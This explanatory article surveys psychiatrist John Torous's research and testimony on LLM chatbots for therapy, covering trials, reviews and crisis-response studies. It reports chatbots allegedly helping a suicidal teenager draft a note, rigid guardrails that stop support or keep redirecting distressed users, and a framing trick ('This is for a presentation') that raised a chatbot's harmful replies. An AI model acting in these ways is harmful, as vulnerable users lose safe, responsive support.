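# John Torous on large language model chatbots for therapy

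## Who Torous is and what benefits he sees in chatbots

John Torous is a psychiatrist and clinical informaticist who directs the Division of Digital Psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and teaches at Harvard Medical School. Since 2023 he has written papers and editorials, and testified before the US Congress, on what happens when people use chatbots such as ChatGPT for help with anxiety, grief or depression. These chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and write new replies instead of choosing from a script. People use the best-known ones for mental health care even though the companies that make them did not design them for it.

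Torous thinks that chatbots already help some people but that nobody has yet shown they work as treatment. *Millions Already Turn to AI for Therapy. Is It Safe?* (Eck, 2026), a feature in Harvard Medical School's magazine, describes his testimony to a House subcommittee in November 2025. He warned members about the millions of Americans who rely on tools that weren't built for therapy, but added that millions also find some support in them and that his own research had found benefits.

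Torous has undergraduate degrees in electrical engineering and computer science, and later took a master's in biomedical informatics. About ten years ago he led work on the American Psychiatric Association's framework for evaluating technology, which helps clinicians and patients decide whether to use a smartphone app in care. He has also served on the US Food and Drug Administration's Digital Health Advisory Committee. His work on apps left him with a low opinion of what the market does without supervision. Eck reports that Torous and his colleagues found in 2024 that only 15 percent of mental health apps referred users to 988, the national suicide hotline. His division now works with the National Alliance on Mental Illness (NAMI), a patient organisation, on MindBench.ai, a public platform for evaluating chatbots.

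Torous declares few interests. In *A Paradigm Shift in Progress* (Torous and Cipriani, 2025), he states that he is editor-in-chief of JMIR Mental Health, which published the paper, and a clinical adviser to the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim on an unrelated project. Other editors handled the paper, and three reviewers read it. An older article by Hays, Farrell and Torous discloses grant support from Otsuka, another drug company. Neither declaration names an AI company.

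### The kinds of chatbot

Findings about one kind of chatbot often do not apply to another. The oldest kind is rule-based, meaning that its makers write the replies in advance and a decision tree selects among them. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a 2026 review, also describes an intermediate, retrieval-based kind, which uses the user's words and their context to find the most fitting response.

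Woebot and Wysa are well-known rule-based chatbots for mental health. *It happened to be the perfect thing* (Siddals, Torous and Coxon, 2024) summarises research showing that their users' depression symptoms improved, but that the effects of such chatbots across many trials were small and did not last. Users also complained of empty, repetitive answers. One interviewee in the paper called the scripted apps "frustratingly dumb".

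LLM chatbots write a new reply to each message. This makes them far more engaging to talk to, but also far harder to predict, since nobody reads a reply before the user does. Some, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are general-purpose products. Others, such as Therabot and Ash, are purpose-built, meaning their makers designed or further trained them for mental health support.

Experts disagree about how much this last difference matters. Sabine Wilhelm, who directs the Center for Digital Mental Health at Massachusetts General Hospital, complained to Eck that press coverage blurs general-purpose chatbots with tools that clinicians developed for patients, and called them "two very different things". Torous is less sure that the specialized tools are better. He and his colleagues have found that smaller models tuned for mental health currently aren't meaningfully safer than the large general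 ones and don't perform meaningfully better, and he expects the general models to become perhaps the safest as well as the most powerful. In a British poll, Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, 66 percent of those who had used chatbots for mental health support named general-purpose ones and 29 percent named platforms specific to mental health.

### First thoughts on ChatGPT

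In 2023, Torous and Charlotte Blease, a health researcher at Uppsala University, set out an early position in *ChatGPT and mental healthcare*, published in the journal BMJ Mental Health. They expected LLMs to benefit mostly clinicians, who could use them to summarise records, cut paperwork and suggest diagnoses that a psychiatrist might not have considered. In June 2023, more than one in ten clinicians in a US survey said they already used chatbots, and nearly half said they meant to.

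The benefits closest to therapy concerned tone. Blease and Torous cite a comparison of answers to 195 health questions posted on Reddit. Physicians who did not know which answers came from ChatGPT rated the chatbot's answers "good" or "very good" nearly four times as often as doctors' answers, and rated them almost ten times more empathic. The chatbot's answers were also four times as long, which may explain some of the gap. Blease and Torous also cite a randomised trial on TalkLife, a peer-support platform, where a chatbot called HAILEY helped supporters word their replies. Readers were more likely to rate the jointly written replies as empathic, and supporters who said they struggled with empathy improved noticeably. Both studies had people judge the quality of a text, and neither tested whether anyone's depression lifted.

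The dangers Blease and Torous list are still relevant. An LLM predicts likely words, so its answer can change with the wording of the question, and it may draw on a bad web page as readily as on a good one. It can also invent facts, state them fluently, and reproduce biases of race, gender and disability from its training data. Patients and clinicians who trust the fluent tone may type in confidential information. Blease and Torous also mention a Belgian man whom a chatbot encouraged to end his life, and the company Koko, which apologised in January 2023 for passing off ChatGPT's emotional support as human.

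They advised testing the models for accuracy and bias first, teaching clinicians and patients about the limits, and keeping clinicians in charge. LLMs should not "disintermediate" clinicians, or cut them out, they wrote. They touched only in passing on patients using the models at home on their own, remarking that people with stigmatised conditions "may be especially inclined" to use such tools. The two returned to the subject in World Psychiatry in 2024. In November 2026, Blease, Hagström and colleagues, with Torous as last author, analysed what mental health professionals in several countries had written about the technology in *Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy*.

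### Nineteen users

By early 2024 patients were already using chatbots for therapy, and Torous joined a study that asked some of them about their experiences. Steven Siddals of King's College London interviewed nineteen people, aged 17 to 60 and living in eight countries, for 49 to 112 minutes each. Most used Pi, a chatbot from Inflection, and several used ChatGPT. They had sought help with anxiety, depression, stress, conflict, loss and romantic trouble.

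Most said that using a chatbot had helped them, and a few called the effect life-changing. They most often praised it as a patient, non-judgmental listener that was always available, which Siddals and colleagues call an "emotional sanctuary". Many valued advice about relationships. One man said a chatbot had helped him understand his spouse's side of a quarrel, which he could not have done alone, and that he now responded more helpfully. Some used the chatbot to prepare for sessions with a human therapist, and one said it had helped him start therapy.

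A scripted chatbot could hardly have supported the more inventive uses. A woman who had broken off contact with her family asked ChatGPT to play her father and forgive her. She knew her real father would never say such things, but she wanted to hear them once. Another user created a group of fictional characters, some cynical and some hopeful, to talk her through a break-up.

Users had many complaints. They said the chatbots offered solutions before people felt heard, forgot what people had told them, and rarely took the lead. One user wanted a coach who would set three things to try and check a week later, but the chatbot gave him a list of suggestions and didn't follow up. He also noticed that it would always take his side, although another user said a chatbot had usefully told her that she had become cynical. A man who had tried more than fifty times said the chatbot was no help when his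 emotions were most intense.

Most participants also disliked the safety guardrails, built-in rules that make a chatbot respond to signs of distress with a warning or a referral to a professional. One young woman told a chatbot that she had already called the crisis line and it had not helped, but the chatbot kept sending her back to professionals. Siddals and colleagues suggest that such scripted responses may take away support when people most want it. This is a serious point about design, but nineteen interviews cannot show whether looser guardrails would help more people than they harmed.

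The interviews also cannot show that chatbots treat anything. Siddals and colleagues advertised on forums for Pi users, on Reddit and LinkedIn, and at King's College, and admitted only people who had had at least three mental health conversations with a chatbot, each lasting twenty minutes or more. This excluded anyone who tried a chatbot once, found it useless and left. Most participants were well educated, comfortable with technology and dealing with milder problems. Nobody measured their symptoms before and after, and there was no comparison group. People tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many would have felt better some months later whatever they did. One participant said that without the chatbot "I would not have survived this way". Her testimony should be taken seriously, but neither she nor her interviewer could know what would have happened without it.

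Siddals and colleagues say much of this themselves, and call for studies that compare chatbots with human therapy or other digital treatments. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, a 2026 survey that also covers young adults, 91.7 percent of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice found it helpful, most of them "somewhat". That is good evidence that young people like the advice, but even a larger sample of satisfied users would not show how chatbots compare with other treatments.

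### How many people do this

The usual answer to doubts about the evidence is that enormous numbers of people are using chatbots anyway, though it is hard to say how many. *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* (Bodner, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a review with Torous as last author, estimates that about 27 percent of AI users have used it for mental health support. The estimate is a weighted average of surveys from 2024 onwards, many of them from companies and charities. The unweighted average is 30 percent.

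They also report that published estimates run from 3 to 70 percent. The ends of that range measure different things. The low figure comes from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, which classed 2.9 percent of 4.5 million conversations as "affective". Because this is a share of conversations, a person who asks Claude for computer code in forty conversations and for comfort in one is a mental health user in a survey, but only one of those 41 conversations adds to Anthropic's count. The high figure appears to come from Common Sense Media, which found that 72 percent of US teenagers had used AI chatbots as "companions", a very broad word. In the same organisation's survey, 12 percent had used them for emotional or mental health support. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* that such figures may not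 measure the same thing.

Most of the surveys never checked that respondents were who they said they were, and Bodner and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI bots may produce 30 to 50 percent of the responses in online surveys of this sort. Reported use of AI for therapy averages 35.8 percent in the fourteen polls with no identity check and 19 percent in the five that did check. One small sample raises the lower average: of its 107 community members, 47 percent had used AI for therapy. The three checked surveys with national samples found 12, 15 and 16 percent.

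These lower numbers look more trustworthy for the general public than 27 percent does. They do not quite contradict it, because a sample of the whole public includes people who never use AI, and the share among users would be higher. Use is probably growing, though this is hard to tell from the surveys. In early 2024, 5 percent of one group of US students had sought such support from a chatbot. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a 2026 study, found 40 percent in another group, but these were first-year students of applied psychology, who may be unusually interested.

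The safe conclusion is that a substantial minority does this, which in a country as large as the United States means many millions of people. Bodner and colleagues found notably little data on older adults and people with diagnosed mental illness, two groups who matter a great deal to a psychiatrist.

### The larger hope

Adoption on this scale is the first reason Torous and the Oxford psychiatrist Andrea Cipriani speak of a paradigm shift. Earlier technologies, such as mental health apps and virtual reality, were supposed to transform care, but patients and clinicians mostly ignored them. When one large health system offered apps to more than a third of a million patients, few clinicians adopted them and few patients kept using them. In contrast, patients found chatbots on their own, and clinicians have begun using AI scribes, programs that listen to consultations and write up the notes.

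Torous and Cipriani concede that popularity will not be enough to get AI adopted in medicine. They expect LLMs to stay for now in wellness, which is loosely regulated, then move into health care as they gain access to health data and clinicians build them into their work, and only later deliver treatment. They expect the need for evidence and regulation to rise at each step. They consider the trial evidence so far weak, but they would be impressed even if a therapy chatbot did no better than a chatbot that talks about the weather, since that would suggest that talking to any chatbot can be therapeutic for some people.

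Today's chatbots mostly imitate cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches patients to notice and revise unhelpful patterns of thought. Human therapists developed it for human therapists to deliver. Torous and Cipriani see no reason why it should be the best therapy for a machine to deliver, and think new kinds may be possible. They also doubt the current definitions of mental illnesses. Psychiatrists diagnose from lists of symptoms, and the reliability of these diagnoses is a well-known problem. If AI could combine what patients say with data on their voice, face, sleep and movement, researchers might replace the current categories with groupings that fit individual patients better and change over time. Torous told Eck that he expects "a quiet revolution" of this kind.

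The sensor part of this plan is called digital phenotyping, a term Eck credits Torous with coining. It means using data from phones and wearable devices to follow a person's mental state. Hays and colleagues illustrate it with an invented patient, Ms. T, who has schizophrenia and complains of insomnia and anxiety. Her phone data show that her anxiety, psychosis and depression are worse when she sleeps badly, which gives her clinician something to investigate that might not have come up in a short appointment. In Torous's more recent example, someone asks a chatbot for help with a goodbye letter to colleagues. The chatbot may not be able to tell from the words alone whether it is a retirement letter or a suicide note, but it might be able to tell from a record of how much time the person has recently spent at home.

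Some evidence supports the idea that phones can detect symptoms doctors miss. According to figures cited in *Using Smartphone-Tracked Behavioral Markers to Recognize Depression and Anxiety Symptoms*, a 2026 study, general practitioners recognise about half of patients with depression, while models using phone data recognise nearly three quarters. The study also describes the field as being at an early stage.

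Torous and his colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could interpret digital phenotyping data, using 153 mock clinical cases. According to Eck, the model identified worsening depression in 100 percent of the cases that had it and worsening anxiety in 83 percent. Its accuracy across all the clinical patterns in the test was 52 percent.

GPT-4 got only about half of all the cases right, so given how well it did on depression and anxiety, it must have got more than half of the remaining cases wrong. Its perfect score on depression is also less impressive than it sounds, because a detection rate doesn't count false alarms. A model that answered "worsening depression" to every case would also score 100 percent. The anxiety result shows that GPT-4 did better than that, but without the rate of false alarms, nobody can say how far a clinician should trust its warnings.

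With several patterns to choose from, 52 percent may well be better than guessing. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models are much stronger, so repeating the test might give very different results. The test also used mock cases, a weakness that a newer model would not fix. Real sensor data are messier, and as Englhardt and Ma (2023) point out, even the link between activity levels and depression is highly uncertain.

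Results from other groups are mixed. BBRF's *Smartphone Sensors + ChatGPT Successfully Tracked & Predicted Symptoms in Adolescents* reports an encouraging pilot study in which phone data and ChatGPT together helped track young people through therapy for depression. Kirovska and Pejović (2025), in *The Reports of My Capabilities Are Greatly Exaggerated*, tested a model small enough to run on a phone and found that it was worse than expected at inferring depression from sensor data.

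All of these tests measure whether a model can recognise conditions that psychiatrists have already defined. Redefining those conditions, the other half of the hope, is harder. Torous and Cipriani explain that earlier attempts had little effect on care because clinicians could not easily use the rival systems to decide which treatment a patient needed, or when. Categories drawn from sensor data will also have to help with those decisions, and nobody has yet tested whether any do.

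## Why Torous says chatbots are not yet proven as treatment

Torous's hopes for chatbots are mostly about the future, and he is more sceptical about the present. In November 2025 he told Congress, in *Written Statement of John Torous MD MBI*, that nobody had yet produced "well-designed, peer-reviewed, replicated research" showing that a chatbot "making mental health claims" was "effective for meaningfully improving clinical outcomes".

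Torous's claim that chatbots are not yet proven as treatment is about evidence, and a treatment can work for years before anyone proves it. To refute the claim, a study would have to meet all of its several conditions.

"Making mental health claims" leaves out ChatGPT and other general-purpose chatbots, since their makers do not sell them as therapy. "Clinical outcomes" means changes in illness, such as fewer symptoms of depression, and does not include user satisfaction, long conversations or high benchmark scores. "Meaningfully" means the change must be big enough to matter to a patient. In a very large trial, a one-point drop on a questionnaire can be statistically significant without anyone feeling better. The older rule-based chatbots have difficulty meeting this condition because their effects are small and short-lived.

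"Peer-reviewed" rules out company reports that no outside expert has checked. "Replicated" means a second study gets the same result, ideally one run by people who did not build the product. "Well-designed" is the vaguest condition, and most of the argument is about what it requires.

### The Therabot trial

The best-known possible counterexample to Torous's view is Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy at Dartmouth College. The psychologist Nicholas Jacobson and the psychiatrist Michael Heinz have worked on it since 2019. According to Psychiatric News (2025), they trained it on simulated therapy dialogues that a team including a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist wrote in the style of cognitive behavioural therapy.

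*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, appeared in NEJM AI in March 2025. The team used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly gave 106 of them access to the chatbot, Therabot, and put the other 104 on a waitlist without access during the trial. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks. They could keep using it for another four weeks without the prompts.

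Symptoms of all three conditions fell significantly more in the Therabot group than on the waitlist, at both four and eight weeks. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) gives average reductions of 51 percent for depression, 31 percent for anxiety and 19 percent for worries about weight and body image. Many users with anxiety went from moderate to mild symptoms, or from mild to below the threshold for a diagnosis. Users spent about six hours with Therabot on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists.

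These results are impressive and concern clinical outcomes. But the percentages compare users with their own starting scores, so they include any improvement that would have happened without Therabot. The fair measure is how much more Therabot's users improved than people on the waitlist.

The researchers also checked participants' conversations with Therabot. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected Therabot 13 times after inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. The trial therefore tested a chatbot under human supervision. Heinz himself said that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) repeats the researchers' warning that such chatbots can endanger users in a crisis when no clinician oversees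 them.

### What a waitlist can show

Torous's main objection is to the comparison group. "In clinical research, everything beats a waitlist control," he told Congress. In their December 2025 paper, Torous and Cipriani wrote, a little more cautiously, that almost anything does. They concluded that the Therabot trial can establish feasibility but not efficacy. It shows that people will use such a chatbot and that researchers can run a trial of one, but not that the therapy works. They also quote the editor of NEJM AI, who compared the state of the field to GPT-1, an early predecessor of ChatGPT from 2018. Torous had already discussed how to assess these chatbots in a June 2025 commentary in The Lancet, written with the cardiologist Eric Topol.

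A chatbot can easily outperform a waitlist because the two groups differ in more than the therapy. Many people get better on their own, and random assignment should make this natural recovery about equal in both groups. But people with the chatbot also get attention, a daily reminder to think about their mood, and a reason to expect improvement. They know they have received the treatment, and they rate their own symptoms. People on the waitlist know they have received nothing, and some may put off looking for other help because they expect to get the chatbot later.

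A digital placebo would share most of these features. It might be a chatbot that is just as friendly and prompts people just as often, but talks about the weather. To see how much the choice of comparison group matters, suppose that depression scores fall by 6 points among people who use a therapy chatbot, 4 among people who use a digital placebo, and 2 among people on a waitlist.

| Comparison | Points credited to the therapy chatbot | What those points include |
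|---|---|---|
| Users' own starting scores | 6 | Natural recovery, the effects of using any chatbot, and the therapy |
| Waitlist | 4 | The effects of using any chatbot, and the therapy |
| Digital placebo | 2 | The therapy |

The chatbot and its users are the same in every row, yet the chatbot's benefit looks twice as large against a waitlist as against a placebo. A company could truthfully advertise the 6-point fall, although the therapy produced only a third of it. The figures also assume that waiting does no harm. If being told to wait leaves people slightly worse off than they would otherwise have been, the waitlist comparison overstates the chatbot's benefit even more.

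Still, "feasibility but not efficacy" somewhat understates what the trial found. Heinz and his colleagues assigned people at random, so they have good evidence that offering Therabot, with staff watching, led to lower symptom scores than offering nothing. But the trial can't show why patients improved. Torous is right if efficacy means that the therapy itself has an effect, beyond the attention and expectation that come with any chatbot.

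The objection is stronger against Jacobson's larger claim that the results are comparable to "gold-standard cognitive therapy", because the trial had no comparison group that saw a human therapist. Jacobson was comparing Therabot's results with those of other trials, whose patients and comparison groups may have been quite different. The two sides agree on what to do next. Dartmouth's own summary of the paper says that future research should include an active control, meaning a comparison group that also gets something, and should compare Therabot with the same amount of in-person therapy.

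### The case for comparing with nothing

The Therabot team also argues that a waitlist is a sensible comparison if people's realistic alternative to a chatbot is no treatment. Jacobson says the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety alone for every available provider. Almost three quarters of the people who received Therabot were getting no medication or other therapy, so being on a waitlist would be much like their usual situation.

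This is a good argument, but it answers a different question from Torous's. A patient who would otherwise get no help should care about the 4 points in the invented example, and it makes little difference to her whether therapy or companionship caused the improvement. A health service deciding whether to pay for a therapy chatbot should also care about the 2 points, because a cheaper and simpler product might deliver the rest.

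Millions of people already talk to ChatGPT about their problems, often for free. For them, the realistic alternative to a purpose-built chatbot is a general-purpose one rather than no help at all. Comparing a purpose-built chatbot with a waitlist doesn't show which of the two chatbots is better.

Torous would be impressed even if a therapy chatbot only matched a digital placebo. It would be good news for patients if chatbots in general turned out to help. But a tie would be bad news for a company that sells its chatbot as therapy, because the therapy would have added nothing. To show that the placebo helped, researchers would also need a third group that got no chatbot.

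### What his reviews found

Torous bases his scepticism on several reviews of the research by his group, the first of which was done before LLM chatbots existed. That review, published in the Canadian Journal of Psychiatry in 2019, found only ten studies. At least 41 mental health chatbots were already on the market that year, most of them claiming to provide therapy.

The group repeated the exercise in the summer of 2025. Bodner, Lim, Schneider and Torous published the results in Current Opinion in Psychiatry as *Efficacy and risks of artificial intelligence chatbots for anxiety and depression*. Torous summarised the results for Congress as more research and bolder claims, but still little high-quality clinical evidence. He gave a trial with a waitlist as an example of the problem, citing a letter that criticises the Therabot trial.

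Yining Hua, an epidemiologist at Harvard, led three further reviews with Torous. The most relevant here, by Hua, Siddals, Ma and colleagues in World Psychiatry, covers 160 chatbot studies from 2020 to 2024. They sorted the studies into three stages: technical tests of the software, small pilots of whether people will use it, and tests of whether symptoms improve. LLM chatbots were the newest kind and the least clinically tested. They accounted for 45 percent of new studies in 2024, but only 16 percent of the LLM studies had reached the last stage, compared with 47 percent of studies across all kinds of chatbot. Some products that companies advertised as "AI-powered" ran on simple scripts.

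A second review, *A scoping review of large language models for generative tasks* by Hua, Na and colleagues, looked at how researchers measure success. They screened 726 articles and found 16 that fit their criteria. Only half used any established measure of a mental health condition, such as a standard depression questionnaire. Others made up their own scales, and one more or less equated depression with the word "sad". Results like these are hard to compare, let alone combine. Hua and her colleagues concluded that the evidence did not fully support using LLMs as treatments on their own.

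Torous told Congress that his team had looked at where many mental health AI tools get their training, and that the most common source was Reddit. He objected to AI learning about mental health mainly from social media. His statement about Reddit comes from the remaining review, *Large Language Models in Mental Health Care* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which covered 34 articles from before December 2023. Reddit appears repeatedly in its list of datasets.

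But researchers built most of the Reddit datasets on that list to train programs that detect stress, depression or suicide risk in people's posts, and posts by distressed people are reasonable training data for that. The datasets for supportive conversation came largely from other sources, including counselling platforms and people paid to act out support chats. One research chatbot learned from real sessions between psychologists and clients. The review also lists the training data of the models behind ChatGPT as unknown. Torous's remark fairly describes the research literature in 2023, but it is weak evidence about the therapy chatbots people now use, and it does not describe the expert-written dialogues used to train Therabot.

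### Trials and reviews since the testimony

A month after Torous testified, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 14 randomised trials with 6,314 participants. The average benefit was 0.30 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect by the usual conventions. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 0.004 to 0.59, and only just excludes an average benefit of zero.

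Zhang and her colleagues estimate an even wider spread between settings, with the true effect in a new setting plausibly anywhere from −0.85, a serious harm, to 1.67, a very large benefit. This is less surprising given how different the pooled trials were. One involved school parents in Hong Kong, another students in an English-speaking course, and a third patients deciding about knee surgery. An average over such different people and products can't show whether a particular chatbot will help a depressed patient.

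The meta-analysis also cannot resolve Torous's objection, because Zhang and her colleagues excluded trials in which the comparison group also used a chatbot. One of their findings is indirectly relevant. Chatbots that mainly offered company and emotional support had larger effects than those built around particular tasks, such as mental health exercises. One would expect this if conversation itself produced much of the benefit, but the two kinds of chatbot were tested in different trials with different participants, which could also explain the gap.

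*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, April 2026) directly compared ChatMind, a purpose-built therapy app, with ordinary ChatGPT and with no chatbot. ChatMind offers solution-focused therapy, a brief method in which the person says what they want to change and gets help finding a small first step. Over three weeks, 44 people were supposed to complete nine sessions with ChatMind, and 60 were supposed to have nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. Another 43 only filled in questionnaires.

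Compared with no chatbot, both products lowered scores on a standard depression questionnaire, ChatMind by 0.47 standard deviations and ChatGPT by 0.44. Neither had a significant effect on a second depression scale, on anxiety or on well-being. ChatMind did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure. Of the people using ChatGPT, 62 percent completed all their sessions, compared with 39 percent of those using ChatMind.

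This is roughly the pattern Torous warned about. If Kuta and her colleagues had compared ChatMind only with no treatment, they could have reported that a therapy chatbot reduces depression. But the trial also included ChatGPT, and that comparison showed no sign that the specialised therapy added anything.

The study doesn't show that the two products are equally good. It was a pilot that the team sized to detect only a very large effect, so it could easily have missed a modest advantage for either chatbot. The participants were not psychiatric patients, and they all knew which group they were in. ChatGPT is also a poor placebo, because people discussed their problems with it and it may well have given them the kind of sensible advice a therapist would. Using a chatbot that talked about the weather as the placebo would better test whether the content of the conversation matters.

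Stricter designs are possible. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 160 people to either the rule-based version of Woebot or a version with generative AI added. The trial was double-blind, so neither the participants nor the researchers were supposed to know who had which version, which removes much of the problem of expectation. But the trial lasted only two weeks, had no follow-up and mainly concerned safety and user experience. It also tested what generative AI adds to Woebot, not whether Woebot works.

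Two other reviews from 2026 reach conclusions close to Torous's, although neither settles the question. Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling*, examined 20 studies and found no registered randomised trial among them. Most of the studies scored chatbots with automatic language metrics, some of which measure how closely a reply's wording matches a reference answer. However, the 20 studies do not include the Therabot trial, which came out two months before the review's search, so the finding describes only the studies collected.

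Leung, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, searched up to March 2026 and found 66 studies of general-purpose models. Only seven collected new data as people used the models, while the rest relied on invented cases, simulations or old records. Leung and colleagues judged the evidence too uncertain to support routine unsupervised use, and warned that "broad accessibility should not be mistaken for clinical readiness". But they left out self-help outside clinical care, which is how most people use ChatGPT for their mental health.

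Thomas Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, is optimistic about purpose-built chatbots but calls the evidence on their effectiveness "thin" in *Chatbot Safety*, a column from early 2026. He thinks they are likely to be safer than general chatbots and could become the first place people go for mental health care. Heinz described a fairly modest role for the technology in VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026). He imagines a patient leaving a session with an assignment, such as facing something they fear, and using a chatbot for guidance while doing it.

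Torous's claim therefore still holds after these studies. Therabot's peer-reviewed trial found substantial clinical improvements, but it had no active comparison, and none of these studies independently replicated it. ChatMind did not outperform an active comparison. The evidence that LLM chatbots can reduce symptoms of depression compared with nothing is somewhat stronger than it was in November 2025, which is consistent with Torous's wording.

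Replication may be the hardest condition to meet. Kuta and her colleagues ran their trial with GPT-4o in the winter of 2024–25 and published it in 2026, when much stronger models were available. The newer models may be better at helping people, but their makers would need new trials to show it, and by the time a second team had repeated those trials, the models might be gone too. Torous told Congress that the field needs to decide whether good evidence for one tool can count for others of the same kind. If it can't, a company that replaces its model every few months may never finish proving that its current product works.

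## How chatbots fail people in crisis and reinforce delusions

Torous doubts that anyone can assume chatbots are harmless, mainly because of what can happen to people who are suicidal or losing touch with reality. This matters because a chatbot with no proven benefit might still be worth trying if it did no harm.

In 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or over 1.2 million people a week, have conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) compares this number to the load on dedicated crisis services. The estimate comes from OpenAI's own automatic classifiers, and *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has independently verified it.

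Small errors can greatly distort a count of something this rare. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so a classifier that wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand would produce 800,000 false alarms, two thirds of the total. It could also miss people who only hint at their plans.

The 1.2 million could include people whom ChatGPT harmed, people whom it helped, and people who would have felt the same without it, so even a perfect count would not show that it made anyone suicidal. To separate these groups, researchers would have to follow users over time and compare them with similar people who don't use chatbots. The figure does show that a great many people may depend on how a chatbot replies.

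### Replies to people in crisis

Torous complains that chatbots often respond to people in crisis by sending them elsewhere, usually to a hotline. A referral may be right, but some users have already called the hotline, like the young woman in the interview study by Siddals and colleagues. Some chatbots also end the conversation. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) liken this to a therapist walking out when the conversation gets difficult. They cite research on crisis lines, where callers often improve while someone stays with them and a sudden disconnection can interrupt that improvement. They admit that the research doesn't prove any particular chatbot rule harmful.

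A referral is also useless if the number is wrong. In a 2024 review, Torous's team found that few mental health apps referred users to 988, and that 14 apps gave crisis numbers that were incorrect or no longer worked. ChatGPT consistently gave an outdated hotline number in one set of tests, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*. Companies can easily fix these errors once they know about them, and Torous wants people to report them through MindBench.ai.

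It is much harder to tell who is in crisis. Torous illustrates this with a goodbye letter, which could be a retirement letter or a suicide note. He hopes sensor data might supply the missing context. Arnaiz-Rodriguez et al. (2026) found that all the models they tested handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly and relied on formulaic replies.

Chatbots also have to judge how serious a crisis is. Someone who wishes not to exist needs a supportive conversation and a safety plan, while someone who has chosen a method and a time needs emergency help. Krishnan and his colleagues had a psychiatrist sort 516 posts from a Reddit suicide forum into four levels of severity. OpenAI's moderation tool, which companies use to flag dangerous messages, matched the psychiatrist's rating on about half of the posts and too often rated them at the most severe level. A general-purpose model, Claude Haiku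 4.5, matched on 59 percent when its instructions defined each level in clinical terms. The comparison somewhat favors the model, since the same psychiatrist wrote the instructions and the moderation tool was not designed to grade severity.

But missing context cannot explain every failure. Morrin and colleagues describe a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversation with ChatGPT and more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. The chatbot allegedly offered to help him write a suicide note. If the allegation is true, the danger was clear from the conversation alone, without any record of his movements.

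### Why long conversations are harder

OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards become less reliable in long conversations. Torous's group tested this in Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*. They took 400 statements, some of which expressed suicidal thoughts, and inserted them into therapy transcripts and artificial conversations after 0 to 200 turns. They then asked 49 models and eight clinicians to identify the suicidal statements.

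The researchers scored the answers with F1, a measure that falls when a reader misses real cases or raises false alarms. The clinicians averaged 0.86 whether the statement came at the beginning or after 200 turns, but every family of models got worse as the conversation went on. Both the length and the content of the earlier conversation contributed to the decline. Repeating the instructions restored most of the lost performance in therapy transcripts.

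Eight of the nine proprietary models still did better than the clinicians after 200 turns, which is an important qualification to Torous's warnings. The strongest models may start so far ahead of clinicians that they stay ahead even as they get worse, at least when instructed to look for suicidal statements. Ordinary users give no such instruction, so the model has to detect the danger while doing what the user asked, and then reply well.

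### Does mental health training make chatbots safer?

Torous's view that tuning a model for mental health does not make it safer rests partly on another 2026 study. He, Mark Kalinich and others compared 127 open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. According to Krishnan and colleagues, the models came from three families and varied greatly in size. Each did three tasks, including spotting suicidal thoughts, with invented cases that psychiatrists had reviewed. Newer and larger models did better, as did models with general training in following instructions. Extra training on mental health, medicine or safety did not reliably improve results.

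Comparing each tuned model with the version it started from is a good way to isolate the effect of tuning, but this comparison covers only the tuned models that people have released for download. A company with better data might get better results. *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) reports that targeted psychiatric training raised a small model's score on 1,737 hard questions from about 25 to 30 percent. The model still got most of them wrong, and answering exam questions is different from helping a suicidal person.

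The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026). Four of its six authors work at Slingshot AI, which makes and sells Ash, a purpose-built chatbot. The paper compared Ash with six general-purpose models, including three versions of GPT-5, on prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. Ash gave potentially harmful replies 6.2 percent of the time, and the others between 18 and 52 percent.

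The paper's other results are less favourable to Ash. All the models scored close to perfectly on two further safety tests. When the researchers added "This is for a presentation" to the self-harm prompts, Ash's rate of harmful replies rose from 0.4 to 10 percent. When asked questions about suicide that clinicians rated as very low risk, Ash answered directly only about 5 percent of the time, while the GPT-5 models did so every time. A chatbot can reduce harmful answers by giving fewer answers, and some users would find that as frustrating as the guardrails that Siddals's interviewees disliked.

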